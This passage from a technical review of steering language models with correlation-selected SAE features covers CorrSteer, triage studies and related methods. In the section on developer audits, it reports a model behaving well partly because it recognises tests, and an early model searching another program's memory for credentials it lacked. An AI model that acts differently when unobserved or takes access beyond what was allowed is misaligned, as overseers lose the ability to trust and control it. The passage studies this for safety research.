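| Vector at layer 22 | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | – |
| Vector at layer 22 | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | – |
| Vector at layer 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 23 | 5 | – | – | +10 | −6 |
| Vector at layer 23 | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | – |

The concept intervention was very unlikely to have been specific, because hazard concepts in the medical model were almost equally active on caught and missed hazards, averaging 0.053 and 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1.

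The paper treats the vectors at layers 22 and 23 as two methods, but both add the difference between caught and missed hazards at the last token, in neighbouring layers, so their similar results are closer to one finding than two. At a strength of 5, the layer 23 vector did clearly better than a random direction, so a direction chosen by correlation had some control in this study. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the strongest setting.

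Some of the changes at low strength may not be caused by steering. The team sampled the original answers at random but always took the most likely token when steering, and this difference alone can change a verdict. That would explain why weak steering corrected as many verdicts as it spoiled. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged as hazards, so we can't tell whether the strongest vector improved the model's judgement or just made it more likely to flag any case as a hazard, as may have happened with refusals in Cho and colleagues' experiment.

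### Improving the ranking

Two papers from August and September 2026 use correlation as a first filter, then try to choose better features from those that pass. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, first tested the usual practice of taking the top $k$ features. Adding more features helped at first, then had no effect or made steering worse. They also kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of these sets beat the top 100. The best of 32 sets will benefit from luck, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking is poor.

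Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, which can leave some parts of a concept with low scores. Their method takes a high-ranking feature and adds the features with the most similar decoder directions, each weighted by its cosine similarity. It improved results for all 24 combinations of ranking rule, task and model in their main experiment, with a median gain of about 1.2 percentage points. In a test on reducing toxic text, adding similar features beat adding random ones from the same pool by 2.0 to 6.1 points. The benefit, though small, therefore depends on which features the method adds.

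In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a passage contradicts a fact the model has memorised, and the model should answer from the passage. They ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about whether the model will follow the passage, then refined the ranking by steering with each feature alone. Most features had little effect, but a few worked better than steering with the whole set. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the most useful feature had ranked below many weak ones by mutual information.

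To find a better set, Zhang and colleagues amplified each feature and recorded which others became more active. They drew an arrow from the amplified feature to each of the five that rose most, and favoured features with many incoming arrows. They then found the layer whose top feature steered best and used the favoured features in that layer and the layers before it. In Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features.

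| Model | Dataset | Many features | Selected few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Macnoise | 55.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise | 43.0% | 75.8% |

The average gain is about 10 points, but more than half of the total comes from the last row, where the older method steered at poorly chosen layers. Without that row, the average is 5.6 points. The smaller sets also did less damage. On NQ-Swap examples where Gemma had already answered from the passage, steering with many features lowered accuracy from 100% to 76.8%, while steering with the selected few lowered it only to 99.2%. These results support testing features by intervention, but the method also used each feature's steering effect to choose the layers, so we can't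 tell from them how much the arrows contributed.

### Steering in a developer's safety audits

Developers have also steered internal features to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic chose ten SAE features and four contrast vectors related to tests or fiction. It picked four of the SAE features because their activity on safety tests had increased during training. It then subtracted each direction while the model responded to 100 scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave.

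Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most and stayed at zero for many of the directions. Ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour.

This is a much better control than the ones in the CorrSteer study, and it shows that some features chosen partly by correlation had a specific effect. But steering affected what the model wrote about tests more consistently than what it did, and in scenarios about financial crime, none of the directions caused misbehaviour. Anthropic also set the steering strength by looking for the largest effects that left the text coherent. The random features were a matched control only for the SAE features, because the contrast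 vectors had different lengths.

In its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a feature that correlated with an action but did not control it as the correlation suggested. An early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Amplifying this feature made the model search less often, because it began to refuse the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model then tried ordinary methods. The feature is useful for detecting the behaviour, but it would be wrong to assume that amplifying it increases the behaviour.

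Correlation and control agreed for other directions in the same audit. Vectors for positive emotions, such as "relaxed", were more active before the model took destructive actions, and adding them made such actions more common. Vectors for negative emotions and for careful thinking showed the opposite pattern in both tests. However, Anthropic chose these groups from a large set of candidates because steering with them had reliable effects, so they don't show how often the two tests agree for features in general.

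### Conditions for success

The CorrSteer and triage studies used different models, SAEs, tasks and labels, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. Some of the conditions below come from experiments that varied one factor within a study, while others are inferences from comparing different tasks or studies.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable pooling of activity over tokens | Tested | In one CorrSteer run, Gemma refused 67.5% of harmful requests with features based on peak activity, 47.1% with activity from all positions and 0% with average activity, compared with 44.6% unsteered. |
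| Suitable strength | Tested | At twice the standard strength, CorrSteer lowered refusals of harmful requests to 7.5%. |
| Enough labelled examples | Tested on MMLU | CorrSteer's gains levelled off at about 4,000 examples. |
| Testing each feature by intervention | Partly tested | Pruning avoided the collapse on maths problems but did not beat an unsteered model. |
| A behaviour that looks similar in every answer | Inferred | CorrSteer worked for refusals and answer format but not for maths, though these tasks also differ in other ways. |
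| A behaviour that the model already shows fairly often | Inferred | CorrSteer did not help with factual questions that Gemma rarely answered correctly. This condition is not sufficient, since Qwen already caught 45% of hazards. |
| A sparse SAE trained on varied text | Inferred | CorrSteer used public SAEs, while the triage team trained a dense one on 400 cases. Neither study tried the other kind. |
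| Labels that don't coincide with the source of the data | Inferred | The triage team did not repeat its feature selection within a single source. |
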